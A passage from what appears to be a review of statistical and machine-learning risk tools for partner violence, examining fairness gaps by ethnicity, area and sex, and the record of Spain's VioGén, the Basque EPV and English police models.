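The second attempt builds the fairness test into training. Chatzistamatis, Tsekouras and colleagues (2026), in *A Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Model for Recidivism Prediction*, trained neural networks to predict a return to prison for any crime, using data on 4,940 people from Bulgaria, 12,422 from Greece and 4,418 from Portugal. The groups were men and women. Ordinary training wrongly flagged women more often than men in all three datasets. The researchers then added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

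total loss = prediction error + α × (false positive gap² + false negative gap²)

A larger α puts more weight on narrowing the gaps between men and women, relative to accuracy. Accuracy fell by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the outcome. The gaps shrank substantially, but eight of the ten were still statistically significant over 100 training runs. Two of the datasets are poor tests of re-offending. The Bulgarian label is the authorities' rating of each person's risk, and the researchers generated the Portuguese data artificially from public statistics and the Greek records.

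The penalty formula has another problem that would matter for partner violence. To measure the false negative gap, Chatzistamatis and colleagues divide each group's misses by everyone in the group, instead of by the people who re-offended. This gives the false negative rate multiplied by the base rate, so a penalty of zero does not mean equal false negative rates. With base rates of 4.3% in the most deprived areas and 2.6% in the least deprived, a network that missed 81% of harmed victims in the least deprived areas would have to miss only 49% in the most deprived to bring this part of the penalty to zero. A police force that wanted equal protection would need to divide by the number of harmed victims in each group. But that rate would be unstable in a group with few recorded cases of serious harm, and training could end up fitting chance differences between a handful of women.

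## Differences measured between groups

There is very little direct evidence on whether trained models for partner violence make more mistakes about some ethnic groups than about others. The most detailed comparison comes from one British police force, whose data include fewer than 200 seriously harmed victims recorded as Asian or Black. There is slightly more evidence on fixed scoring tools, but the samples are small or the tests are incomplete.

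### The British model by ethnicity and area

Turner and colleagues (2022) checked their model separately by the victim's ethnicity, as officers recorded it, and by neighbourhood deprivation. The table gives their figures for partner cases before the model made any predictions.

| Victim group | Share of cases | Serious harm within a year | Graded high by officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4.9% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
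| Black | 3.3% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| European | 57.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Ethnicity not recorded | 34.4% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Most deprived tenth of areas | 37.1% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Second and third tenths | 32.4% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Fourth to sixth tenths | 19.6% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Least deprived four tenths | 10.9% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Officers graded Asian and Black victims as high risk more often than European victims, although recorded serious harm was less common among Asian and Black victims. Officers graded about 16 Asian victims as high risk for every 10 who were later seriously harmed, compared with about 10 European victims for every 10 harmed. The gap was wider in cases between relatives, where officers graded 3.3% of Asian victims as high risk and 1.0% suffered serious harm, compared with 1.3% and 1.2% of European victims.

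Officers may have overrated the danger to Asian victims, perhaps because DASH includes questions about honour-based abuse. Or Asian victims may have suffered more harm than the files show, because they were less likely to call the police again. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks for domestic abuse* (2025), the criminologist Sarah Pemberton claims that DASH fails to reflect the lives of victims from the "global majority", meaning people who are not white. In this force, officers using DASH did not give minority victims fewer high grades. But those high grades may have gone to the wrong people, and the grades were poor predictors overall.

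Turner and colleagues then used a single cut-off for all partner cases, at which the model flagged about as many cases as officers had graded high. The model had a higher true positive rate and positive predictive value than officers' grades in every ethnic group and every band of deprivation, and the researchers conclude that everyone benefited. Gaps between the groups remained, which is unavoidable when base rates differ. The paper shows each group's rates in box plots but does not give the size of the remaining gaps in the text.

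That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on few cases for some groups. The partner data cover about 60,000 couples, including roughly 100 Asian and 70 Black victims who suffered serious harm. If the model identified 19% of those 70 Black victims, matching its overall rate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. Researchers would need about 400 seriously harmed Black victims to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 19% for European victims and 14% for Black victims. This is nearly six times as many as this large force recorded in three years. The data on relatives include only about six seriously harmed Black victims, and the model would be expected to identify fewer than one of them.

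The comparison by deprivation is more reliable because it includes about 960 seriously harmed victims from the most deprived areas and about 170 from the least deprived.

The officers' published true positive rate of 3.7% is probably about half the real one. Correcting it would shrink the model's lead, probably most for Asian victims, because officers graded them high risk most often. Officers who rate 5.6% of a group as high risk would identify about 5.6% of those later harmed even if they graded at random.

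The claim that everyone benefited also leaves out false positives. A court would need false positive rates by the ethnicity of the accused, but this comparison does not use the accused's ethnicity.

### What a model learns without being told

Turner and colleagues did not give the model the victim's ethnicity. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes a common worry that, if recorded incidents are more common in one community, such a tool may learn to treat membership of that community as a sign of danger, and so stigmatise it.

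The British figures suggest that underestimating risk is just as likely. Recorded serious harm was less common among Asian and Black victims than among European ones, so a model given ethnicity might have lowered their scores, all else being equal. If the lower rates reflect under-reporting to the police, women would then have been denied protection because their community reports less. Leaving ethnicity out reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because the police still have little on file about a victim who has never called them.

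The British model uses neighbourhood data, but two English police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, warn that including postcodes could lead a model to discriminate against populations that live in identifiable places. The warning appears in their published record of DARAT, a random forest for grading domestic abuse cases that was then still in development. The developers planned to leave personal characteristics out of the model and use them only afterwards, to check how it affects different groups. The record gives no results of such checks.

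A tool can become fairer to broad groups while becoming less fair to people who belong to two of them at once. Suppose a model identifies 20% of harmed victims among Black and white people alike, and 20% in poor and wealthy areas alike. It could still identify 10% of harmed Black victims in wealthy areas and 30% in poor ones, but 30% of harmed white victims in wealthy areas and 10% in poor ones. The British comparison by Turner and colleagues did not test combinations of ethnicity and deprivation, and it included only about 70 seriously harmed Black victims, too few for such a test to show much.

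### Missing data on the accused

Police often lack the records needed to check for differences by the ethnicity of the accused. *Describing Patterns of Known Domestic Abuse Among Different Ethnic Groups* covers three of the 43 police forces in England and Wales. In one large force, half of domestic abuse suspects had no self-defined ethnicity on file. Among suspects whose ethnicity was known, repeat rates, typical harm and risk grades were broadly similar across groups. But in all three forces, police solved a smaller share of cases with Asian suspects than with suspects from most other groups.

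That difference could distort a trained model. The British model relies heavily on past charges. If police are less likely to solve a case when the suspect is Asian, an Asian man will tend to have fewer charges and a lower score than other men with the same history of violence, and his partner will be less likely to receive help.

Turner and colleagues argue that a model has an advantage over officers here, because anyone with the data can check its output for inconsistencies between groups, whereas nobody can inspect an officer's reasoning in the same way. The argument is sound in principle, but the check depends on accurate ethnicity records. Officers who guess a victim's ethnicity will sometimes be wrong, and random errors of this kind make groups look more alike than they are.

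The main results for other trained models combine all groups. In the Philadelphia arraignment study, forecasts of "no arrest" were right about 90% of the time. The 10% error rate could, for example, be an average of 8% in a group that received three-quarters of those forecasts and 16% in everyone else. The German team that built Lizzy could not record ethnicity.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Most of the public argument about race and risk scores concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts re-offending of any kind, not partner violence specifically. Ferraro and Websdale summarise the dispute in *Are Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) risk assessment tools racially biased?*

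In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the COMPAS risk scores of 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and followed them for two years. Among those who did not re-offend, the tool wrongly classed 44.9% of Black people as high risk, compared with 23.5% of white people. Among those who did re-offend, it wrongly classed 28% of Black people as low risk, compared with 47.7% of white people.

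Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied by calculating what share of the people classed as high risk did not re-offend. It was 37% for Black people and 41% for white people, so a high score was slightly more reliable for Black people. Both calculations can be right, because recorded re-offending was more common among Black defendants.

A similar pattern has been found outside Florida. *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) tested a general pretrial tool, which no court used, on data from New York City defendants. Its overall accuracy was similar across racial and ethnic groups, but Black defendants were more likely than Hispanic or white defendants to be misclassified as high risk.

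Ferraro and Websdale also describe a study of 34,794 federal offenders in the United States, which found that a risk score predicted re-offending equally well for Black and white people. Black people had higher average scores, and criminal history explained about two-thirds of the difference. This is relevant to partner violence, where the strongest predictors also come from police records. The study cannot show whether those records are fair, because both the score and the outcome depend on arrests.

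### Race and partner-violence scoring tools

In about 2018, Ferraro and Websdale concluded that nobody had the data to determine whether risk tools for partner violence were racially biased. They also found no validated partner-violence tool for pretrial release decisions.

APRAIS is a seven-question tool that police in Arizona use at the scene. A victim who answers "yes" to at least four questions counts as high risk. She is 10.5 times as likely to suffer a severe assault in the next seven months as a victim who answers "yes" to no more than one. But about 15% of high-risk victims suffer one, so if a court used the scores against the accused, about 85 of every 100 high scores would be false alarms. If Black men received a disproportionate share of high scores, most of the additional men flagged would not have been about to commit a severe assault.

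A racial gap could also arise before anyone calculates a score. Police in Arizona tell victims that their answers may be disclosed in court. Ferraro and Websdale suggest that victims in some poor Black neighbourhoods may be more reluctant to take part because they fear being seen to cooperate with the police. Victims who refused would miss the referral to support services, and a test that used only completed forms would not detect this. This is a hypothesis, as Ferraro and Websdale had no figures on refusals by race.

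Connecticut has since provided some data. Court staff there assess people arrested for partner violence, usually within a day, to advise the court on protective orders and supervision. They use two scoring forms:

- The DVSI-R (Domestic Violence Screening Instrument – Revised) has 11 items on the risk of further violence. Seven of them concern past behaviour, including arrests, convictions and breached orders.
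- A five-item supplement covers signs of deadly danger: separation, threats to kill, use or threatened use of a deadly weapon, strangulation, and threatened or attempted suicide.

A "yes" from either the defendant or the victim adds a point on the supplement, and two points mean "high danger". Researchers followed 4,665 men arrested in the second half of 2014 for violence against a female partner. Of these men, 41% were non-Latino white, 33% African American and 26% Latino.

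Average scores on the supplement were similar, at 1.00 out of five for African American men, 1.09 for Latino men and 1.15 for white men. Over the next 18 months, each extra point was associated with 65% more recorded dangerous behaviour, such as strangulation or death threats. The strength of that association did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity, and the researchers reported minimal bias. One likely reason is that the questions cover what a man did to his partner, not how often police arrested him.

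But the test of the link shows only whether risk rises equally steeply with the score in each group, not whether the same score means the same risk. In the same analysis, African American men had significantly more recorded dangerous behaviour than white men with the same score, age and employment status.

The researchers' test would find no bias if each point on the score multiplied average recorded incidents by the same factor in both groups, even if one group had a higher average at every score. For example, if men with a score of zero averaged 0.3 recorded incidents in one group and 0.4 in another, and each point multiplied both figures by 1.65, men with a score of two would average 0.82 incidents in the first group and 1.09 in the second. A court that read both scores alike would underestimate the danger to partners in the second group. The real difference in Connecticut may reflect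 violence, reporting or policing, and the data cannot show which.

The researchers also tested only the supplement for racial bias, not the DVSI-R, which guides the same recommendations and draws more on criminal history. African American men were more likely to face felony charges at the first arrest, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for DVSI-R scores. This suggests that African American men scored higher on the DVSI-R, so any racial gap in recommendations is more likely to come from the DVSI-R than from the supplement.

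The direct evidence on ODARA comes from *The Effects of Race and Gender When Predicting Intimate Partner Violence Recidivism* (Hilton and Radatz, 2024). Hilton and Radatz studied 448 cases that included Black and white men and women, and found few significant differences between groups. The overall AUC was 0.59, well below ODARA's average of 0.69.

With a sample of 448, the study could detect only large differences in accuracy between groups. If the sample were split equally among Black men, white men, Black women and white women, each group would have about 112 people, of whom about 37 had a new police report. Two groups' AUCs would have to differ by about 0.16 to be statistically significant. ODARA could therefore be almost useless for one group, with an AUC of 0.52, and moderately useful for another, at 0.66, and the difference would not be statistically significant. Even if ODARA was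 equally accurate for all four groups, it was a weak predictor for each of them.

ODARA has ranked offenders by risk fairly well in different populations, but its predicted two-year re-offending rates have been poorly calibrated, and higher-risk populations need new norms. If an ethnic group has a higher rate of recorded re-offending than the sample used to set the norms, the tool will understate that group's risk even when it ranks its members correctly.

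### Women as perpetrators

Most tools come from research on men who assault women, which is partly why Hilton and Radatz included women. *Assessing Intimate Partner Abuse Risk in Female Perpetrators* reports tests of three tools on women whom police had identified as abusers, with samples of 410, 60 and 229. VP-SAFvR, a statistical screening tool used by police in Victoria, Australia, predicted further partner abuse and further family abuse. Overall judgements made with B-SAFER predicted physical violence against a partner. The Modified Lethality Screen gave mixed results for severe abuse. The researchers concluded that the tools work consistently for women and men.

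Any such test can mislead because police sometimes record a victim as the aggressor. If a woman's partner keeps attacking her and police keep recording her as the abuser, a high score for her will appear to have correctly predicted that she would be violent. The tool would have predicted that police would return to the house, but not which partner was dangerous.

In Manchester, Grogger and colleagues found that the recorded perpetrator was a man in 83.4% of incidents. The remaining 27,000 or so calls should be enough to measure a model's errors separately for male and female perpetrators. But their label includes later violence by either partner, so it would first have to be split by who attacked whom.

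Turner and colleagues' model multiplies the odds of serious harm by 1.61 if the abuser is male and by 0.73 if the victim is male. All else equal, the odds are therefore about 2.2 times as high for a woman abused by a man as for a man abused by a woman. Near the threshold, a case with a male victim needs a worse history before the model flags it. This may be justified, since women suffer more of the recorded serious harm. But if men are less willing than women to report serious harm, the gap in the model is too wide.

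### Same-sex couples

There is even less evidence on same-sex couples. Grogger and colleagues excluded them. Turner and colleagues did not, but their model has no separate term for same-sex couples, so it combines the effects of the victim's sex and the abuser's sex. In that model, the odds are 1.4 times as high for a woman abused by a woman, and 1.6 times as high for a man abused by a man, as for a man abused by a woman.

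Those two figures may be a poor guide to risk in same-sex couples. In a mixed-sex couple, the abuser's sex determines the victim's, so data from such couples show only the combined effect of 2.2. The elastic net tends to split an effect like this between overlapping predictors. If it had assigned the whole effect to the abuser's sex, the predicted odds would have been 2.2 times the baseline for two men and equal to the baseline for two women, with no change for mixed-sex couples. Only data from same-sex couples can show which split is right, and these couples are probably a small minority of the data. Their scores may therefore depend more on the elastic net's penalty than on their outcomes.

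In the United States, the DVSI-R appears to predict further violence by women in both same-sex and different-sex couples. Police who need a tool for same-sex couples would do better to start with evidence like this than with a model trained almost entirely on different-sex couples.

### Migrants and Indigenous people

The four ethnic categories in the British data do not separate migrants from people born in Britain, so they cannot show whether the model works for migrants. There is reason to doubt that it does, because a man who has recently arrived may have a long history of violence abroad but nothing in British police files. According to the DARAT record, the force's files may also lack later crimes by people who live outside its area. If a man's earlier and later violence are both missing from the files, the model would give him a low score and the prediction would count as correct.

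The evidence on Indigenous people mostly covers the violence and the records, not prediction errors. Ferraro and Websdale note the very high rates of severe abuse and partner homicide among Black and American Indian women, and argue that the reasons for those rates matter more than whether the tools are biased. Those priorities are fair, but the two questions are connected because a tool's error rates depend partly on how common the violence is.

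Most of the Aboriginal women whom police in Victoria, Australia, named as aggressors had already been recorded as victims. Comparing error rates between Aboriginal and other women would therefore mean little until someone had checked, case by case, which women police had recorded in the wrong role.

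## Systems in use and how police and judges respond to them

A model's error rates describe what would happen if police followed every prediction, but an officer or judge may accept, change or ignore the score.

Most tools that police use every day do not rely on machine learning. Spain's VioGén and the Basque Country's EPV add up fixed points for each answer, much as ODARA does, and with DASH the officer decides the risk grade. Two English projects use trained models, but neither was being used for live decisions as of its latest public report.

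| Tool | Method | Output | Who can change it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | Fixed weights | Five risk levels | Officers may raise the level but not lower it | In use since 2007, reformed in 2025 |
| EPV, Basque Country | Fixed weights | Score for severe violence | Judges decide for themselves | In use since 2009 |
| DASH, United Kingdom | Questionnaire and judgement | Three grades | The officer sets the grade | In use, with some forces moving to DARA |
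| DARAT, Hampshire and Thames Valley | Random forest | Three grades | Supervisors, who would need stronger evidence to lower a grade | In development |
| DAAT, West Yorkshire | Trained model | No incident, less serious or more serious | Officers, who assess the case before seeing the score | Trial planned for 2025 |

### How VioGén turns answers into protection

The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in every region of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. It covers violence by a man against a woman who is or was his partner, and each case is one dyad. The procedure before the 2025 reform appears in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by a Barcelona organisation that examines algorithms:

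1. When a woman reports violence, an officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. They include weapons, death threats, extreme jealousy, the man's suicidal behaviour and the woman's intention to leave him.
2. The software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and converts the total into a risk level.
3. The officer accepts the level or raises it.
4. The level determines the woman's protection and the date of her next assessment. A new attack triggers a new assessment straight away.

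The developers calculated the weights for an earlier version of the form from data on 3,907 women who reported violence in autumn 2015, and followed them until the end of April 2016. They built the model on 60% of the cases and tested it on the rest. Experts then doubled the weights of most of the 13 indicators that they linked to homicide. The table gives the cut-offs from that version, on a scale that runs to 77 points, as well as the later review schedule and the distribution of the 69,469 active cases in 2021.

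| Level | Points | Next routine review | Share of active cases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unappreciated (negligible) | Up to 9.4 | None listed | 45.3% |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 60 days | 41.8% |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 30 days | 12.0% |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 7 days | 0.8% |
| Extreme | Over 45.3 | 72 hours | 0.02% |

Women at the higher levels get patrols near their homes, access to a shelter and police monitoring of the man's movements. At the extreme level, police can guard a woman around the clock. Women at the lower levels mainly get follow-up calls, according to a 2024 New York Times investigation that The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, republished.

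The developers set the cut-offs partly to match the number of women the police could protect, but the cut-offs then stay fixed until the ministry revises them. Eticas therefore goes too far in concluding that police give only as many extreme scores as they have the resources to handle, and that budget cuts directly reduce a woman's chance of protection. The share of active cases at medium or above also rose from 5.8% in 2015 to 12.9% in 2021, even as the total number of cases grew. But a "low" level does partly mean low priority, and a woman who hears it may reasonably think it describes only her danger.

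In 2019 the ministry added a second score for the risk of homicide. Its developers report that it flags 84% of homicides and correctly leaves 60% of other cases unflagged, with a positive predictive value of 19%. Those figures imply that about one case in ten in their sample was a homicide, whereas about 0.03% of all the women VioGén has assessed since 2007 were later killed. In 100,000 such cases, the score would flag about 25 of the 30 women who would be killed, along with about 40,000 others. A flag can prompt a closer look at a case, but it is a very poor predictor of whether a particular woman will be killed.

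### Women killed after a low score

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their flat near Madrid. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer entered the answers to VioGén's 35 questions, the system rated her risk as "low", and the police accepted that rating. Her husband spent that night in custody and was released the next day.

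Hemid won a restraining order a few days later, but her husband moved to a flat less than 500 metres away. According to family and friends, he kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, and says the lawyer replied that the police would do nothing because the risk score was low. Seven weeks after the first report, her husband stabbed her to death and killed himself.

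The police have not released the completed form, so outsiders cannot tell which answers produced the score. Neighbours who heard Hemid's screams told the New York Times that police had not interviewed them. Nobody had asked the staff at her children's school either, though they had seen signs of trouble. The police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. A court had ordered the man to keep away, but when he came back, the low score became a reason not to act. Hemid died after about 50 days, before the routine review that women at the low level were due after 60.

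In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess her risk properly and protect her.

By 2024, VioGén had assessed 247 of the 990 women killed by a current or former partner since 2007. The ministry would not disclose their scores, but the New York Times used judicial reports from 2010 to 2022 to find scores for 98 of the women killed. Of these, 55 (56%) had a negligible or low score. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) wrongly gives the figure as 55 of 247, the number of women assessed, which makes the share of low scores look much smaller.

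The 55 also have to be compared with the number of women who got such scores. From 2015 to 2021, 87% to 94% of active cases were at the two lowest levels, so the other 43 women killed came from roughly one case in ten. On these rough figures, a woman at medium risk or above was at least five times as likely to be killed as a woman at a lower level, even though she had more protection. VioGén separates more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, but more than half of the women killed were in the group that got the least help.

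### The ministry's case for VioGén

The Interior Ministry argues that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. It also objects to judging VioGén by the risk scores given to women who were later killed, because some died more than a year after their first assessment and others were killed by a different partner. Both objections are reasonable. A fairer test would count homicides committed by the assessed man within a fixed period after each assessment, but only the ministry has the data to do that.

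The main evidence for VioGén is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create the system, told the New York Times that there would be more homicides and violence without it. But the fall could have other causes. For example, if more women now report less dangerous partners, the repeat rate will fall even if nobody is safer. Juanjo Medina, who co-wrote the British studies of DASH, said that VioGén's effectiveness remains unclear. Comparing trends with Catalonia and the Basque Country would help to separate these explanations, although the police there use their own tools.

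According to the ministry's figures, about 8% of women at the negligible risk level and 14% of those at the low level reported another attack. With the 2021 distribution of risk levels, women at these two levels who reported another attack make up between nine and ten of every 100 women with active cases. If the overall rate is 15%, most of the women who reported another attack had one of the two lowest scores.

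Police commanders defend VioGén as a way to set priorities. Francisco Javier Curto, who oversees gender violence cases for the military police in Seville province, said about 20 new cases arrive a day and protecting every victim would be impossible. A police union said one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims in some places. Without a score, the police would still have to choose whom to protect, and the British evidence on officers' grades gives little reason to expect them to choose better.

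### What the Eticas audit could measure

Eticas asked the ministry for information in 2018 and later offered a free, confidential audit. Ministry officials met its staff but never gave them the data. Eticas therefore carried out an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports women who have survived abuse. Part of the method is public. A doctoral thesis by López Ossorio explains the statistical model behind the earlier form, including the cut-offs, but outsiders cannot check the model without the case data.

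Eticas used public court records of women killed between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén. Of these women, 126 had reported their killer to the police. Courts had given protection to 55 of them, and Eticas counted the other 71 as false negatives, as if each had received a low score. But judges decide whether to grant protection orders, and their decisions can differ from the score. Hemid, for example, had an order despite a low score. The calculation therefore reflects the decisions of both police and courts, and it leaves out every woman who survived because she was protected.

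Eticas also reports that women without children were "systematically assigned" lower risk scores, but its data contain no scores. They show that, among women who were killed, 48 of 100 mothers had received protection, compared with 6 of 21 women without children. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and Eticas compared five characteristics, so one such gap is not surprising. The claim is still worth checking in the ministry's data.

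The interviews are the more useful part of the audit, because they show how police collect the answers that go into the software. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021, and over 80% described problems with the questionnaire. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Another waited 12 hours at the police station for a different officer after the first one called her a liar. A migrant woman said that police in one city refused her complaint, but police in another city accepted it, and VioGén then gave her a high score. About 35% of the women never learned their risk level.

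Eticas found these women through the foundation's network, so the percentages may not apply to all victims. However, The New York Times reported a similar problem. A woman it calls Luz repeatedly got a low score because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything, and some of the officers knew her personally. Her level rose to extreme after a specialist lawyer helped her. Better weights would not have corrected her low scores, because her answers were incomplete.

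### The 2025 reform

In January 2025 the Spanish government announced VioGén 2. The software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information about each victim, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Some women also get personalised protection plans, and agencies can share information more easily. Officials described the changes as a long-planned update and said the extra information would make predictions more accurate.

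With the lowest label removed, police no longer tell a woman that they found no appreciable risk, and a judge can no longer refuse an order on that basis. But the change does not make the score any better at distinguishing women at higher risk from those at lower risk. Its practical effect depends on what the women formerly at the lowest level, about 31,000 in 2021, now receive. If they get a routine review every 60 days, officers will have far more reviews and less time for each.

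Spain's Interior Ministry has since trained officers in the new rules and set up a committee to examine each killing. The committee could find out which answers were wrong and which warnings nobody passed on, if it also examines similar cases in which the woman survived. Delegations from other countries have continued to visit, including the British Parliament's Women and Equalities Committee in May 2026.

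### A trained model for VioGén

González-Prieto, Brú and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime*, tested whether a trained model could outperform VioGén's fixed weights. One member of the team worked for the state security department that runs VioGén. They used 44,463 cases from October 2016 to October 2017 and grouped the women by the number of later attacks that police recorded: none, one or two ("low"), or three or more ("high").

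Their best model, nearest centroid, turns each woman's answers into 250 numbers, calculates the average profile of each group, and assigns a new case to the group whose profile it most resembles. The researchers judged the models by a measure they call police protection, which adds three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of "none" predictions that were right, the F1 score for "low" predictions, which combines how reliable and how complete they were, and the share of women in the "high" group whom the model identified.

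| Method | Police protection (maximum 3) |
|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 1.59 |
| VioGén, depending on how its five levels become three | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| Decision trees | 1.08 |
| Random forests | 1.05 to 1.06 |

These results are less impressive than they look. A model that predicted "high" for every woman would score 1, because it would identify everyone in the "high" group and get nothing for the other two parts of the score. In the first comparison, the F1 score for the "high" group was 0.14 for nearest centroid and 0.10 for two of the VioGén versions. If nearest centroid found half of the women in that group, an F1 score of 0.14 would mean that only about 8% of its "high" predictions were right. Nearest centroid was also less accurate than the decision trees across the three groups combined.

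The random forests probably did badly because the settings the researchers tried did not give rare groups more weight. The best forests had only one tree, so they were effectively single decision trees. The comparison therefore does not show that forests are unsuitable for the Spanish data.

The team also proposed a hybrid to make the change gradual. It starts from VioGén's prediction and moves towards the trained model's prediction one risk level at a time, with a set probability of taking each step. If VioGén predicts "none", the trained model predicts "high" and the probability is 10%, the hybrid predicts "none" 81% of the time, "low" 18% and "high" 1%. Police could raise the probability if repeat attacks fell. In one example, wasting 4% more police resources raised the protection measure by 13%.

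Under the hybrid, two women with identical answers could get different protection because of a random draw, which would be hard to explain to the one who got less. The random draw would also let researchers compare similar women who received different protection. The team rules out a control group without protection for legal and moral reasons, but the hybrid would come close to creating one.

The ministry does not appear to have adopted either model. In 2022, Eticas found no evidence that the ministry was considering the nearest centroid model, although the ministry had signed a data analysis agreement with the software company SAS in 2020. Spanish officials told the New York Times in 2024 that they were exploring the use of AI in VioGén. Neither The Star nor Sanz Gallardo describes a trained model in the 2025 reform.

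### The Basque score and its use in court

The Basque police have used a separate tool, EPV, since 2009, partly because they had too few officers trained to assess partner violence. Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, one of whom is a Basque judge, analysed it in *Judging the algorithm* (2022, revised March 2026).

Clinical psychologists developed EPV from police interviews about 1,081 men whose partners had reported them in 2005 and 2006. Police had classed 269 of the men as severely violent and 812 as less severely violent. The psychologists compared the two groups on 58 questions and kept the 20 that separated them best. In the original version, each "yes" added one point, and 10 or more meant high risk. A revision in 2010 gave some answers more points but added no new cases.

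| Cut-off | Severe cases flagged | Less severe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 48% | 19% |
| 12 | 29% | 6% |

At a cut-off of 10, EPV flagged 129 severe cases and 151 less severe ones, and missed 140 severe cases. The developers called this a reasonable balance. Lowering the cut-off to 8 would have avoided about 46 misses and added about 133 false alarms, so 10 is the better choice only if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is low for a tool meant to identify men who might kill. The Los Angeles sheriff's department treated a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm, though it was predicting much less serious events.

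The table shows how well EPV's questions sort men by violence they had already committed. No one followed these men to see who attacked again, although Valdivia and colleagues describe the 140 as high-risk cases that EPV misclassified. The developers also chose the 20 questions using the same cases, and some, such as those about injuries and weapons, partly describe how severe the violence was. EPV's accuracy in predicting new violence is therefore unknown, but it is probably worse than these figures suggest.

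The police send the score to the court with their report, and some judges have only an hour to decide on protective measures. A judge told the researchers about trying repeatedly, without success, to find out how the police had arrived at a score. The revised tool replaces missing answers with an average of the others, but the report does not show whether any were missing. It also leaves out that "low" means low compared with other men whom women have reported to the police, who are already a dangerous group.

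In one case from 2018, the police scored a man as low risk because he had made no death threats and his ex-wife did not think he would kill her. The judge considered him high risk because he was stalking her and her daughter, walking around their home and ringing their entryphone. The 20 questions used for the score did not cover this. The judge also pointed out that a defence lawyer can use a low score to argue against restrictions, although police adopted the scoring to save time. This is only one judge's experience.

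### England after "DASH doesn't work"

In August 2025 the safeguarding minister, Jess Phillips, told the BBC that DASH doesn't work. Studies of its accuracy support her on predicting serious harm, since officers' grades were little better than guessing. DARA, the questionnaire that police chiefs have chosen to replace it, is mainly meant to make coercive control easier to identify, so it may improve what officers record without making their grades good predictors of serious harm.

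West Yorkshire Police still used DASH in October 2025 and planned to introduce DARA later. Public evidence up to late 2026 suggests that police are slowly moving from one questionnaire to the other, and that no trained model has replaced these questionnaires nationally.

Hampshire and Thames Valley Police are developing DARAT to work alongside DASH. One version predicts whether either person in an incident will be a victim or suspect again within a year, and another predicts only for the suspect. A prediction of "standard" means no further domestic offending, "medium" means some, and "high" means an offence from a list of those that cause or threaten serious harm. The model uses details of the incident, two years of police history, warnings on file, missing person reports and earlier DASH answers.

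The forces report that DASH grades matched these outcomes in 46.83% of cases and that an initial version of DARAT was 20 percentage points better, making it about 67% accurate. Whether 67% is good depends on how often offending continues, which the forces do not publish. In the British force that Turner and colleagues studied, 77.5% of partner cases had no new domestic incident within a year, so predicting "standard" for everyone there would have been right more often than DARAT's 67%. The rate of further incidents is probably higher in the DARAT data, which include every incident, whichever person is the victim or suspect next time.

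The forces also say that DARAT is nearly three times as sensitive as DASH to the most serious outcomes, but they do not give error rates for each grade. If DASH grades identified 6% of serious cases, as in the 2019 British study, a tool three times as sensitive would still miss more than 80%.

DARAT's developers also have incomplete plans for handling the effects of past protection. They sensibly intend to exclude suspects who could not re-offend because they were in prison. But they assume that earlier police action probably changed few outcomes, because little is known about what prevents domestic abuse. The Manchester study of criminal charges suggests otherwise, since it found a substantial effect. The developers published their account in February 2024, when DARAT was not in use for decisions, and had not updated it by May 2026.

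West Yorkshire Police prepared for a live test of a model called DAAT, with advice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2025), researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Evidence Based Policing trained the model on a quarter of a million domestic abuse incidents and tested it on another quarter of a million. They started with more than 140 predictors and later reduced the number. The report does not name the algorithm or give any accuracy figures.

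DAAT predicts one of three outcomes for the next year: no further domestic incident, a less serious one or a more serious one. Police and other professionals would consider the prediction alongside the DASH answers and their own experience. The less serious category includes possession of controlled drugs, so differences in how police search people may affect which cases are put in it.

The force planned a six-month trial in Leeds, starting in 2025, and would judge the accuracy of the predictions after 12 months. Even if the trial started on time, the last cases could not have a full year of follow-up before 2027. The force will compare the model's errors with those of DASH by race, gender, disability and other characteristics where it has the data. The test also has to compare the groups with one another, because a model could beat DASH in every group and still miss far more victims in one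 group than in another.

The ICO advised against collecting more data about minorities to make the model more accurate for them, because that would put a small population under closer police scrutiny. It also warned that a DAAT score could become a general marker of danger on a man's file and influence police in matters unrelated to domestic abuse. To limit this, the force would have to control who can see the score and check how they use it.

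### Whether people follow the score

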